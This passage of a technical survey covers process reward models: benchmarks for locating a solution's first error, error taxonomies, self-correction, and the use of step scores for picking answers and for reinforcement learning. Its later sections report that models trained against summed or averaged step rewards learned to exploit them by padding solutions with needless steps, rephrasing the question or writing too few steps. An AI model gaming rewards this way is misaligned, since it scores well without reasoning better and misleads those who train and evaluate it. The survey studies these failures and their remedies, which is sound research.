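ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open PRMs on them, and only the two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM located more than half of the errors on average. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 53.9% and the 72-billion-parameter version 58.1%. The next best PRM, which was trained on human labels, averaged 38.2%.

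These averages give a quarter of the weight to GSM8K, which has only seven such solutions. If all 521 solutions count equally, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM located about 66% of the errors and the smaller one about 56%.

Comparing these solutions with all faulty solutions shows which PRMs depend on the final answer. The table gives the percentage of errors each PRM located.

| PRM | Source of its labels | MATH, all faulty | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, all faulty | Omni-MATH, right answer |
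|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 18.9 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers and a stronger model | 36.4 | 27.7 | 23.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 48.0 | 50.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a judge that agree | 74.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 64.5 |

When the final answer was right, the PRM trained only on rollouts located at most half the share of errors that it located when the answer was wrong. This is expected, given how rollouts are used to label steps. The PRMs trained on human or filtered labels did about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. Trace errors are therefore not necessarily harder to find, but a PRM can learn to overlook them.

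### What the benchmark leaves out

The solutions in ProcessBench come from models released in 2024 or earlier, some with only 1.5 billion parameters. They average between five and nine steps, and many of the first errors come early. Newer reasoning models write much longer, self-correcting solutions, so a model that scores high on ProcessBench may not check those solutions well. Models score lower on Hard2Verify, a more difficult test.

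ProcessBench also records only one error per solution. Zheng and colleagues chose this because steps that build on a mistake, like the last line of the fence solution, are hard to judge. This simplifies labelling, but a checker gets no credit for finding a second, independent mistake. It also gets no credit for flagging a nearby step, so choosing step 3 when the error is in step 2 counts the same as approving the whole solution.

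Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AURORA*, object that reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, including those after the first mistake. They built a separate test, UniversalBench, that scores predictions over whole, long solutions. *MPBench* (2025) has one task for finding the first error and another for finding all of them. ProcessBench has no labels for steps after the first error, so *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) assumed they were all wrong, while acknowledging that this may not match how reasoning works. ProcessBench also doesn't label the type of error, which is the focus of *PRMBench* (2025).

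### Two scores for the same PRM

A scoring PRM gives each step a number, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The same scores can earn credit or not depending on that threshold. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the fence solution scores of 0.97, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.90. The first error, the missing post, is at step 2. With a threshold of 0.7, the PRM correctly reports step 2 as the first error. With 0.5 it reports step 3, and with 0.98 it reports step 1.

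Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four sets. *R-PRM* (2025) used a fixed threshold of 0.5. For the PRM in *FreePRM* (2025), the best threshold was 0.9, and F1 fell sharply at higher thresholds.

This may explain why EurusPRM-Stage2 has an average F1 of 31.3 in the paper by Zhang and colleagues but 46.6 in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The difference changes its rank from level with the original Math-Shepherd PRM to above Skywork-PRM-7B.

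Neither paper explains the difference or gives the threshold it used for this PRM. The lower score seems to come from too strict a threshold, because the PRM rejected most sound solutions in all four sets, even GSM8K. Implicit PRMs are especially prone to this problem because their step rewards are not probabilities and so have no natural threshold such as 0.5.

The threshold may not be the only cause. The two teams got F1 scores of 47.3 and 67.0 on GSM8K, but the scores would have been the same if both teams had started from identical step scores and chosen the best threshold on that set. Either one team didn't tune the threshold that way, or the two calculated the step scores differently. For example, one may have used each step's own reward and the other the running total.

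The higher score is probably closer to what the method can do. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tuned both the threshold and the way of scoring steps on GSM8K, and a different implicit PRM reached 43.2. But a difference of a few points between scoring PRMs from separate papers means little unless both papers used the same procedure.

### Finding the first error in an agent's actions

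An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a shop's booking system. Its steps are actions and messages, and some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of agents at work, from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The records have 8,509 steps in total.

Two experts labelled each step as correct and useful, as neutral, or as wrong. Neutral steps are reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. Later steps that depend on an uncorrected mistake also count as wrong, as in the labelling of long mathematical solutions. The experts agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing their differences.

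First-error accuracy, the main measure for locating errors, is the share of all records in which the model correctly identifies the first error or the absence of any. Unlike F1, it doesn't balance faulty and sound records. The best of the 20 models tested was Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on.

| First-error accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: searching for facts | GAIA: web research | BFCL: using tools | τ²-Bench: customer service | Average |
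|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reasoning | 70.4 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 61.2 | 41.2 | 43.6 | 50.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.4 | 33.6 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 43.7 |

The same 4-billion-parameter model, trained by TIPS on mathematics instead of agent tasks, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench. The difference in measures is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On Omni-MATH, for example, o1-mini's F1 of 82.4 corresponds to a plain accuracy of about 79%.

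Gemini labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly but scored 65.8% on finding the first error. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes many later ones, which makes it easier to see that something is wrong than to find where it began. Models also tended to label too many steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value may only become clear later.

Omissions are also hard to spot. In one record, the agent accepts a customer's claim without using a tool to check it, and spotting this error requires knowing what the agent should have done.

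## Can models say what kind of mistake it is?

Models can often tell that a solution is wrong without being able to say what went wrong. A full diagnosis requires detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the first wrong step, naming the type of mistake and correcting it. Researchers have built several classifications of errors to train and test checkers, but there is only modest evidence that naming a mistake makes it easier to find.

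### One solution, four tasks

The fence solution shows how the tasks differ. It reached the correct bill of 44 dollars through two mistakes, a missing post in step 2 and a multiplication error in step 3.

| Task | Good response | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The solution contains an error | Accepting it because 44 dollars is right |
| Locate | The first error is in step 2 | Reporting the false multiplication in step 3 |
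| Name | Step 2 overlooks the post at one end | Calling it a calculation error |
| Correct | 9 posts cost 54 dollars, so the bill is 44 | Fixing only the multiplication, which gives a wrong bill of 38 |

Detecting an error tends to be easier for models than locating it, and suggesting a fix tends to be harder still. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) tested models on records of agents solving mathematics problems. Even commercial models distinguished correct records from incorrect ones less than 65% of the time. They were worse at locating errors, often flagging a nearby step but missing the cause, and worse still at suggesting a usable fix.

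However, a model can correct a mistake without finding it, by solving the problem again. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to grade-school problems. Claude 3 Haiku marked only 10% of these solutions as wrong but corrected 29% when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 marked 82% as wrong and corrected 27%. The detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

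### Six types, with a detector for each

In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) sort the errors in mathematical solutions into six types. They call these errors hallucinations, a term for model output that is false or unsupported.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The question says 2 apples, but the step says 3 |
| Logical inconsistency | An earlier step gives a week 7 days, but this one uses 6 |
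| Instruction inconsistency | The question asks for a fraction, but the step gives 0.25 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | Sydney is the capital of Australia |
| Fabrication | Atlantis has 1.2 million people |

Step 2 of the fence solution is a context inconsistency, because the question puts a post at each end. Step 3 is a calculation error.

The researchers made training data from correct solutions. A language model first checked whether a step could contain a particular type of error, since a step without numbers, for example, can't contain a calculation error. Llama-3-70B then wrote a faulty version of the step. This produced 12,000 examples from GSM8K and 12,000 from MATH, with equal numbers of each error type.

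The researchers trained a separate PRM to detect each type. To score a solution with *L* steps, FG-PRM combines all six:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{6}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{t,i}$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the probability that step *i* is free of errors of type *t*. A sound step barely changes the sum, but a very low $p_{t,i}$ from any one detector lowers it a lot.

FG-PRM's average F1 for detecting the types of error injected into MATH solutions was 0.499, compared with 0.513 for GPT-3.5 and 0.490 for Claude 3 Haiku. It did better than both at detecting conflicts with the question, earlier steps and instructions. The general models did better at detecting false and invented facts, probably because they are larger and contain more factual knowledge.

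In one of the paper's examples, FG-PRM catches one error but misses another. The solution works out the surface area of a box with sides 5, 7 and 11, and reaches the right answer, 334, despite both errors. FG-PRM gives step 7 a score of only 0.07 because that step contradicts an earlier one, while a PRM trained without error types gives it 0.80. But both PRMs accept step 6, which takes 2 × 5 × 7 to be 74 instead of 70.

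### Two types before a verdict

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses only two types of error. A *math error* is a faulty calculation, a misused formula or an invalid inference. A *consistency error* is a conflict with the question, an earlier step or an established constraint.

PathFinder-PRM reads each step twice. It first predicts whether the step has a math error and whether it has a consistency error, making both predictions at once so that neither influences the other. It then reads the step again with those two labels and gives the probability that the step is correct and useful.

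A step can contain both types of mistake. For example, "There are 8 gaps, so the gardener needs 8 posts" is an invalid inference and also conflicts with the question.

Most of the roughly 400,000 training samples came from PRM800K. Its human labels show which steps are bad but not why, so a language model added the error types. The researchers discarded samples in which that model found nothing wrong with a step that people had rejected. This removes samples where the model missed an error, but not those where it gave an error the wrong type.

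### Nine tests of a checker

*PRMBench* has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. It covers three dimensions: simplicity (is the reasoning free of needless steps?), soundness (are the steps right?) and sensitivity (does the checker notice missing conditions and subtle traps?). These dimensions have nine subtypes:

| Subtype | What the checker must do | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
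|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simplicity:* redundancy | Flag unnecessary steps | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| *Simplicity:* circular logic | Flag reasoning that returns to its start | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| *Soundness:* empirical | Flag statements that contradict known truths | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| *Soundness:* step consistency | Flag steps that contradict each other | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| *Soundness:* domain consistency | Flag a rule that holds only in other cases | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
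| *Soundness:* confidence | Flag false claims stated confidently | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| *Sensitivity:* prerequisites | Flag missing conditions | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| *Sensitivity:* deception | Flag subtle changes that look right | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| *Sensitivity:* multiple solutions | Accept different correct solutions | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Overall | | 68.2 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

*PRMBench* scores a checker by combining its F1 for finding wrong steps with its F1 for recognising right ones. The checker only judges whether each step is right and doesn't have to name the type of error. The benchmark therefore measures which types of error a checker can detect, and a high score doesn't mean that the checker could explain them.

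Scores on two subtypes can be misleading. A redundant step can be true, so a PRM trained to find false statements may score poorly on redundancy even if it finds false statements well. The problems with multiple solutions contain no errors, so a checker that accepts every step gets a perfect score on them. Many PRMs do tend to accept steps, including wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of right steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones, compared with 82.9% and 58.2% for GPT-4o.

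The missing post in the fence solution could count as a domain inconsistency here, since a fence in a closed loop has as many posts as gaps. It could also count as a neglected condition. A mistake's type therefore depends on the classification, which makes results hard to compare between papers.

### Does naming the type improve detection?

Pala and colleagues tested this by retraining PathFinder-PRM without parts of its design. In one version, the first reading predicted only whether the step had any error, and the other version skipped the first reading. The table gives scores on ProcessBench and *PRMBench*. The last column is accuracy on mathematics problems when the PRM chose each step of a solution from eight candidates.

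| Version | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench | Accuracy when guiding a solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a verdict | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| One error label, then a verdict | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Verdict only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Separating the types added 2.5 points on ProcessBench but only 0.4 on PRMBench. It added 2.9 points in guiding a solver, but that is an average over six sets of problems, and almost all of the gain comes from the two smallest. The full version solved two more problems from AIME and four more from AMC, another American school competition. On the other four sets, the differences were small and did not all favor the full version.

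FG-PRM seems to show a larger benefit, but there is another explanation. These are its results for choosing among 64 solutions, with the same small base model, Longformer, in every trained version:

| Method of choosing | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88 | 48 |
| One PRM, right-or-wrong labels | 89 | 54 |
| One PRM that names the type | 90 | 54 |
| Six PRMs, one for each type | 94 | 57 |

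A single PRM that named the type of error did no better on MATH than one that only classified steps as right or wrong. The gain appeared with six PRMs, so it may come from combining several models. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the single PRM had few examples of each type and tended to output "no error". Training six PRMs on right-or-wrong labels would help show whether the gain comes from combining models or from naming the type of error.

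### Injected errors and real ones

FG-PRM's training errors and most of the *PRMBench* problems come from correct solutions that a language model altered to include mistakes. For *PRMBench*, GPT-4o altered solutions from PRM800K. This method lets researchers know each error's type and make equal numbers of every type. But the errors are one model's imitations of each type of mistake, and a detector may learn to recognise that model's style.

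Equal numbers of each error type also don't match ordinary use. In Li's experiment, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of DeepSeek's other mistakes were errors of logic or misread problems. These figures are rough because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek made only 30. Still, a checker's average over equally common types could easily differ from the share of a particular model's errors it would catch.

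The labels can be wrong too. Volunteers checked a tenth of *PRMBench* and judged over 92% of the alterations correct.

Li and colleagues also tested FG-PRM on real errors. Five experts labelled solutions that ChatGPT had written for MATH problems, with 50 solutions for each type of error. The results were similar to those on injected errors. For context inconsistencies, for example, FG-PRM had an F1 of 0.526, against 0.394 for an ordinary PRM. This is good evidence that the training carries over to some real mistakes. But each solution had at least one error of the target type, so we can learn little from the test about how often FG-PRM would wrongly flag errors in sound solutions.

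*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources. Its five datasets cover mathematics, medicine, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Some of the flawed solutions contain errors that models inserted and experts reviewed or rewrote, while the researchers found others by adversarial selection. Experts also described what was wrong. The researchers wanted these descriptions because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Such a judge gets full credit on a test of detection but may fail on harder problems.

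### Does knowing the location help with correction?

The best-known early experiment is in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether models could find the first mistake in solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time, although people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

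The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. It kept the steps before it, generated up to eight replacements for the wrong step until one differed from the original, and continued from there. As a control, they did the same from a random step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Task | True location (%) | Random location (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 |
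| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Knowing the location of the mistake clearly helped, but retrying from a random step gave about half the benefit on most tasks. Even with the true location, most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title overstates how well models can correct themselves.

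Correction can also turn right answers into wrong ones, because a solution with a right answer may contain a mistake. On the shuffled objects task, this happened to 6.7% of right answers. At those rates, the method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%, and would make no difference at about 87%. In simulations where some of the mistake locations were wrong, gains outweighed losses on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were right.

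Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find this result unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes no more skill than solving the whole problem. They asked whether models could find the location of an error themselves. Eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, wrote their solutions one complete thought at a time. When an answer key showed that the answer was wrong, the model chose the first faulty thought and started again from the one before it. This corrected enough solutions to give a lift of 15% to 31%.

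Part of that improvement probably comes from repeated attempts, since the system also uses the answer key to decide when to stop. In a more informative comparison, where both versions used the same answer key, the model corrected 34% more solutions with numbered thoughts than when the researchers joined the thoughts into continuous text and asked it to quote the faulty passage. Clear boundaries between steps therefore seem to help.

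Telling a model the wrong location of an error can make it less likely to correct the error. When Li gave models hints based on their own guesses about the location, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, too few to mean much. The hints were unreliable, and they also left the faulty solution in view, whereas Tyen and colleagues removed everything from the mistake onwards.

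Telling a model which step looks wrong may also not be enough for it to fix the error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to flag suspect steps in grade-school problems. When told that a flagged step looked wrong, the model corrected at most 11.8% of its errors, though it left all the correct steps unchanged.

### Finding a student's first mistake

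Teachers usually have the right answer, so *LLMs cannot spot math errors* tested whether a reference solution helps models find a student's first mistake. It used one set of 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems, written by a language model simulating students, and another set of wrong solutions from PRM800K.

In one problem, a space station has three identical sections, and the student must find the total number of kitchens. The student correctly finds 5 kitchens in each section but gives 5 as the total. The reference solution reaches 15 by a different method in half as many steps, so its lines don't match the student's. The researchers therefore had each model use the reference to correct the student's solution while keeping the student's method. Here, the corrected version matches the student's solution until the sixth step, where the student forgot to multiply by 3.

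| Accuracy in locating the first error (%) | No solution | Reference | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade-school problems** | | | |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| **PRM800K** | | | |
| Llama3.1-405B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

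Llama and GPT-4o got most of their gain on the grade-school problems from having the reference at all. The corrected version helped more on PRM800K, where solutions are longer and harder to match line by line, but even then neither model located more than half of the errors.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math got worse because its corrections often left the student's first mistake in place and added false steps later to force the right final answer. Comparing the student's work with such a correction doesn't reveal the step the model has to find, because both contain the same mistake.

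The type of mistake also affected where models located the error. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error much too late, perhaps because a misreading is hard to notice until it affects later steps. They placed errors involving missing or extra quantities slightly too early. Calculation errors showed no such pattern.

Feedback for students has to be right about the cause of a mistake as well as its location. *MathEDU* (2025) compared models' feedback with teachers' and found that the two rarely matched closely. Some of the models' feedback was otherwise correct but pointed to the wrong place.

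### Are good solvers good at diagnosis?

A model that can't solve a problem should be worse at checking someone else's solution to it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, appear to confirm this. They had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems from ProcessBench and, separately, find the first error in the supplied solutions. On MATH problems, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 24.6% when it had not. The gaps for GPT-4 and for grade-school problems were between 34 and 42 points.

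But the measurements look faulty. The two models located the error in only 4.7% to 10.0% of the solutions that had one. GPT-5's F1 on GSM8K was 9.2, while the older GPT-4o scored 79.2 on the same set in the original ProcessBench tests. One likely cause is step numbering, which starts from 0 in ProcessBench. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 describes exactly the mistake that the experts marked but calls it step 3 instead of step 2, and the paper counts this as a failure to locate the error. GPT-5's accuracy of 30.5% at solving the MATH problems is also implausibly low, perhaps because the scoring rejected right answers in a different format.

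The models got most of their credit for accepting sound solutions. Sound solutions are more common for easy problems, which the models are also more likely to solve. This alone could create the association, so the result can't show that being able to solve a problem helps a model locate errors in it.

Other evidence suggests that the link between solving problems and finding mistakes is weak. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, a model's ability to solve a problem poorly predicted whether it would locate the student's mistake. How closely the reference solution matched the student's work mattered far more. Qwen2.5-72B-Math was good at solving the problems but the worst at diagnosis. On ProcessBench, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 45.5, while the general version scored 61.2. Extra training in solving problems can evidently leave a model worse at checking solutions.

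## What happens when step scores pick answers or train models?

Step scores can help pick a correct answer from several attempts, but they often do little better than a majority vote. Using them as training rewards is riskier, because a model trained against a process reward model (PRM) tends to learn to score well without reasoning better. Newer methods reduce this risk by changing how they combine step rewards or by letting a final-answer check override the PRM.

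### Turning step scores into one number

To compare whole solutions, researchers have to combine each solution's step scores, and how they combine them can change which solution ranks highest. Suppose solution A has four steps that score 0.9 each, and solution B has three that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7.

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.656 | 0.686 | B |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
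| Average | 0.900 | 0.893 | A |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |

The product falls with every extra step, even a good one. The minimum doesn't penalise length, but it ignores every weakness except the worst.

Using only the last step's score ignores the other scores, but it makes sense for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Suppose such a PRM scores a solution's steps 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The early scores are low only because most of the problem was still unsolved. Multiplying the scores gives 0.27, which penalizes the solution for early uncertainty that it later resolved, while the last score is based on the whole solution.

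Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, recommend using the last step's score for Monte Carlo PRMs and the product or minimum of the step scores for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge. Their detailed results support the recommendation for Monte Carlo PRMs only weakly. With Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the last score gave 64.1% accuracy and the product 64.2%. With RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, another open Monte Carlo PRM, the last score gave 63.1% and the product 64.9%.

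### Why best-of-N is a poor test of a PRM

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers, so a PRM can score lower because it correctly penalizes wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer. Many contained wrong steps, and the share grew as the problems got harder. A PRM that gives these solutions low scores may instead choose one with more plausible steps but a wrong answer.

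The researchers also looked at where each PRM's lowest step score fell, since that score largely determines both the product and the minimum of the step scores. For four open PRMs, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In a seven-step solution, it would fall there by chance about 14% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs worked much like outcome reward models (ORMs).

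Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the practice of tuning PRMs for best-of-N. Rollout labels may also contribute, because a failing solution's chance of recovery falls as it approaches its wrong answer. A PRM that estimates this chance should therefore give its lowest score near the end.

### Step scores against a majority vote

A majority vote picks the most common final answer and needs no scorer. The table compares it with several reward models on solutions from solvers with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The last column uses a different mix of test sets, so figures are comparable only within a column.

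| Average accuracy (%) | 7B solver, 8 solutions | 72B solver, 8 solutions | 7B solver, 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 69.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| At least one right answer | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.3 |

Only the largest PRM beat the vote in every column, and its lead with the stronger solver was half a point. The ORM of the same size did about as well. Step scores therefore gave no clear advantage in picking answers, and every method missed many right answers among the samples.

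Lightman and colleagues' PRM beat voting by a much larger margin, 11.6 points on recent examinations. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also found a clear benefit when their PRM chose among 1,024 solutions from an older, weaker solver. Its choices were right on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for voting. A weak solver's most common answer is often wrong, which probably leaves a PRM more room to help.

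A general language model can pick answers as accurately as a trained step scorer if it compares solutions directly. With the 7B solver, accuracy was 65.3% when QwQ-32B-Preview marked each step and the solution with the highest share of correct steps was chosen. When QwQ-32B-Preview instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy was 67.6%, the same as for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

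### Searching with step scores

A PRM can also guide a solution while the solver is still writing it. In greedy search, the solver proposes several next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps several partial solutions going at once. Monte Carlo tree search also runs some of them to the end, and uses the results to decide where to look next. From partial solution *s*, it picks the step *a* with the highest value of

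$$\text{UCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

*Q* is the estimated value of the step, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the partial solution and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the step. The constant *c* controls how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried. Favouring these steps lets the search return to a branch that greedy search would have abandoned.

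Greedy search with eight candidates per step generates about as much text as eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver. Greedy search guided by their 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 66.6%, while an ORM of the same size choosing among eight complete solutions reached 66.5%. The smaller PRM reached 63.5%, one point above a majority vote. One reason for the small gains may be that a correct step may not lead to a solution, and greedy search cannot backtrack.

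More thorough search methods are more accurate when they have enough time. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that tree search was the most accurate method with a large generation budget, followed by beam search, best-of-N and then voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at short time limits because it is simple and fast, and tree search overtook it only at longer ones.

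### How adding up rewards pays for padding

In reinforcement learning, the usual return for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. This encourages a model to write more steps. If a PRM gives every sound step 0.9, a four-step solution gets a total of 3.6. Adding six steps that restate the question or recheck easy arithmetic raises the total to 9.0. Summing also lets high rewards for good steps offset low rewards for bad ones, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

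*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained with process reward model (PRM) rewards learned to exploit them by repeating unnecessary steps. The paper proposes two remedies. Clip caps the rewards, and Delta uses the difference between neighbouring step scores as the reward. Most of the terms cancel when Delta's rewards are summed, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes.

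If step scores are averaged, a solution can raise its score by adding easy steps while leaving an error in place. Four steps scored 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.75, but adding six easy steps at 0.95 would raise the average to 0.87. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Correctness* when they added the average step score to the outcome reward. Solutions became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell below that of training on answers alone.

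Another option is to penalise repetition directly, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does by subtracting 0.3 from the reward if a solution goes in circles without reaching the right answer. A right answer gets full marks whatever its step scores, which removes the incentive to collect partial credit but also gives full marks to right answers with faulty steps. Some models learn to write extremely few steps instead of padding, another exploit that Liu and colleagues note in their survey.

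### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it changes the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$ is the chance that a model μ, the prover, reaches the right answer after step $a_h$ is added to the partial solution $s_h$. Restating the question leaves this chance unchanged, so it earns no reward for progress. The full reward for a step is $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$, where π is the model being trained and α is the weight on the progress term $A^{\mu}$.

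The prover has to differ from the model being trained, because otherwise the extra term leads to the same updates as outcome rewards alone. It also has to be moderately strong. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

One way to adjust the strength is to give the prover *K* attempts and count it as successful if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose *p* is 0.05 after one step and 0.20 after a better one:

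| Attempts | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

Four attempts separate the two steps best. They also worked better than two or 32 when progress scores guided beam search. With this guidance, beam search was over 8% more accurate than an ORM choosing among finished solutions. The saving in computation is less clear, since the paper reports 1.5 to 5 times in its abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results section.

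In reinforcement learning with two Gemma models, adding progress rewards gave over 7% more accuracy than outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The smaller, 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, even though the models in training soon overtook it, so the gain can't come just from imitating a stronger model.

Setlur and colleagues also tried using a strong prover's chance of success itself as the reward. The trained models only rephrased the question, which earned reward because a strong prover could still solve the rephrased problem. This fits Jia and colleagues' proof that such rewards can lead to a bad policy, while rewards for progress preserve the best policy.

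Progress here still means a higher chance of reaching the right answer. In the fence problem, the estimated chance of success from the invented rollouts is 0.25 after the missing post and 0.875 after the false multiplication. The multiplication would therefore score +0.625, more than any other step. Setlur and colleagues accept this because a model may have to write some incorrect steps while it explores.

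### Taking the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. If step *w* has the lowest reward in a solution of *n* steps, the return for step *t* is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Suppose a PRM gives a solution's steps the rewards below, with a negative number for the wrong one:

| Step | Reward | Return with a sum | Return with PURE |
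|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2, wrong | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

With a sum, the wrong step gets a positive return because later steps make up for it. With PURE, more good steps can't improve the worst one, so padding earns nothing. In practice, the researchers approximate the minimum by reweighting the rewards:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

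With a small *T* (the paper used 0.1), the lowest reward gets most of the weight, and ordinary training code can still add up the results.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With PURE, PRM rewards alone raised average accuracy to 49.3%, close to the 48.3% from answer rewards, and matched the accuracy of answer rewards on MATH problems in about 30% as many training steps. Combining PRM rewards with known answers for a tenth of the problems raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

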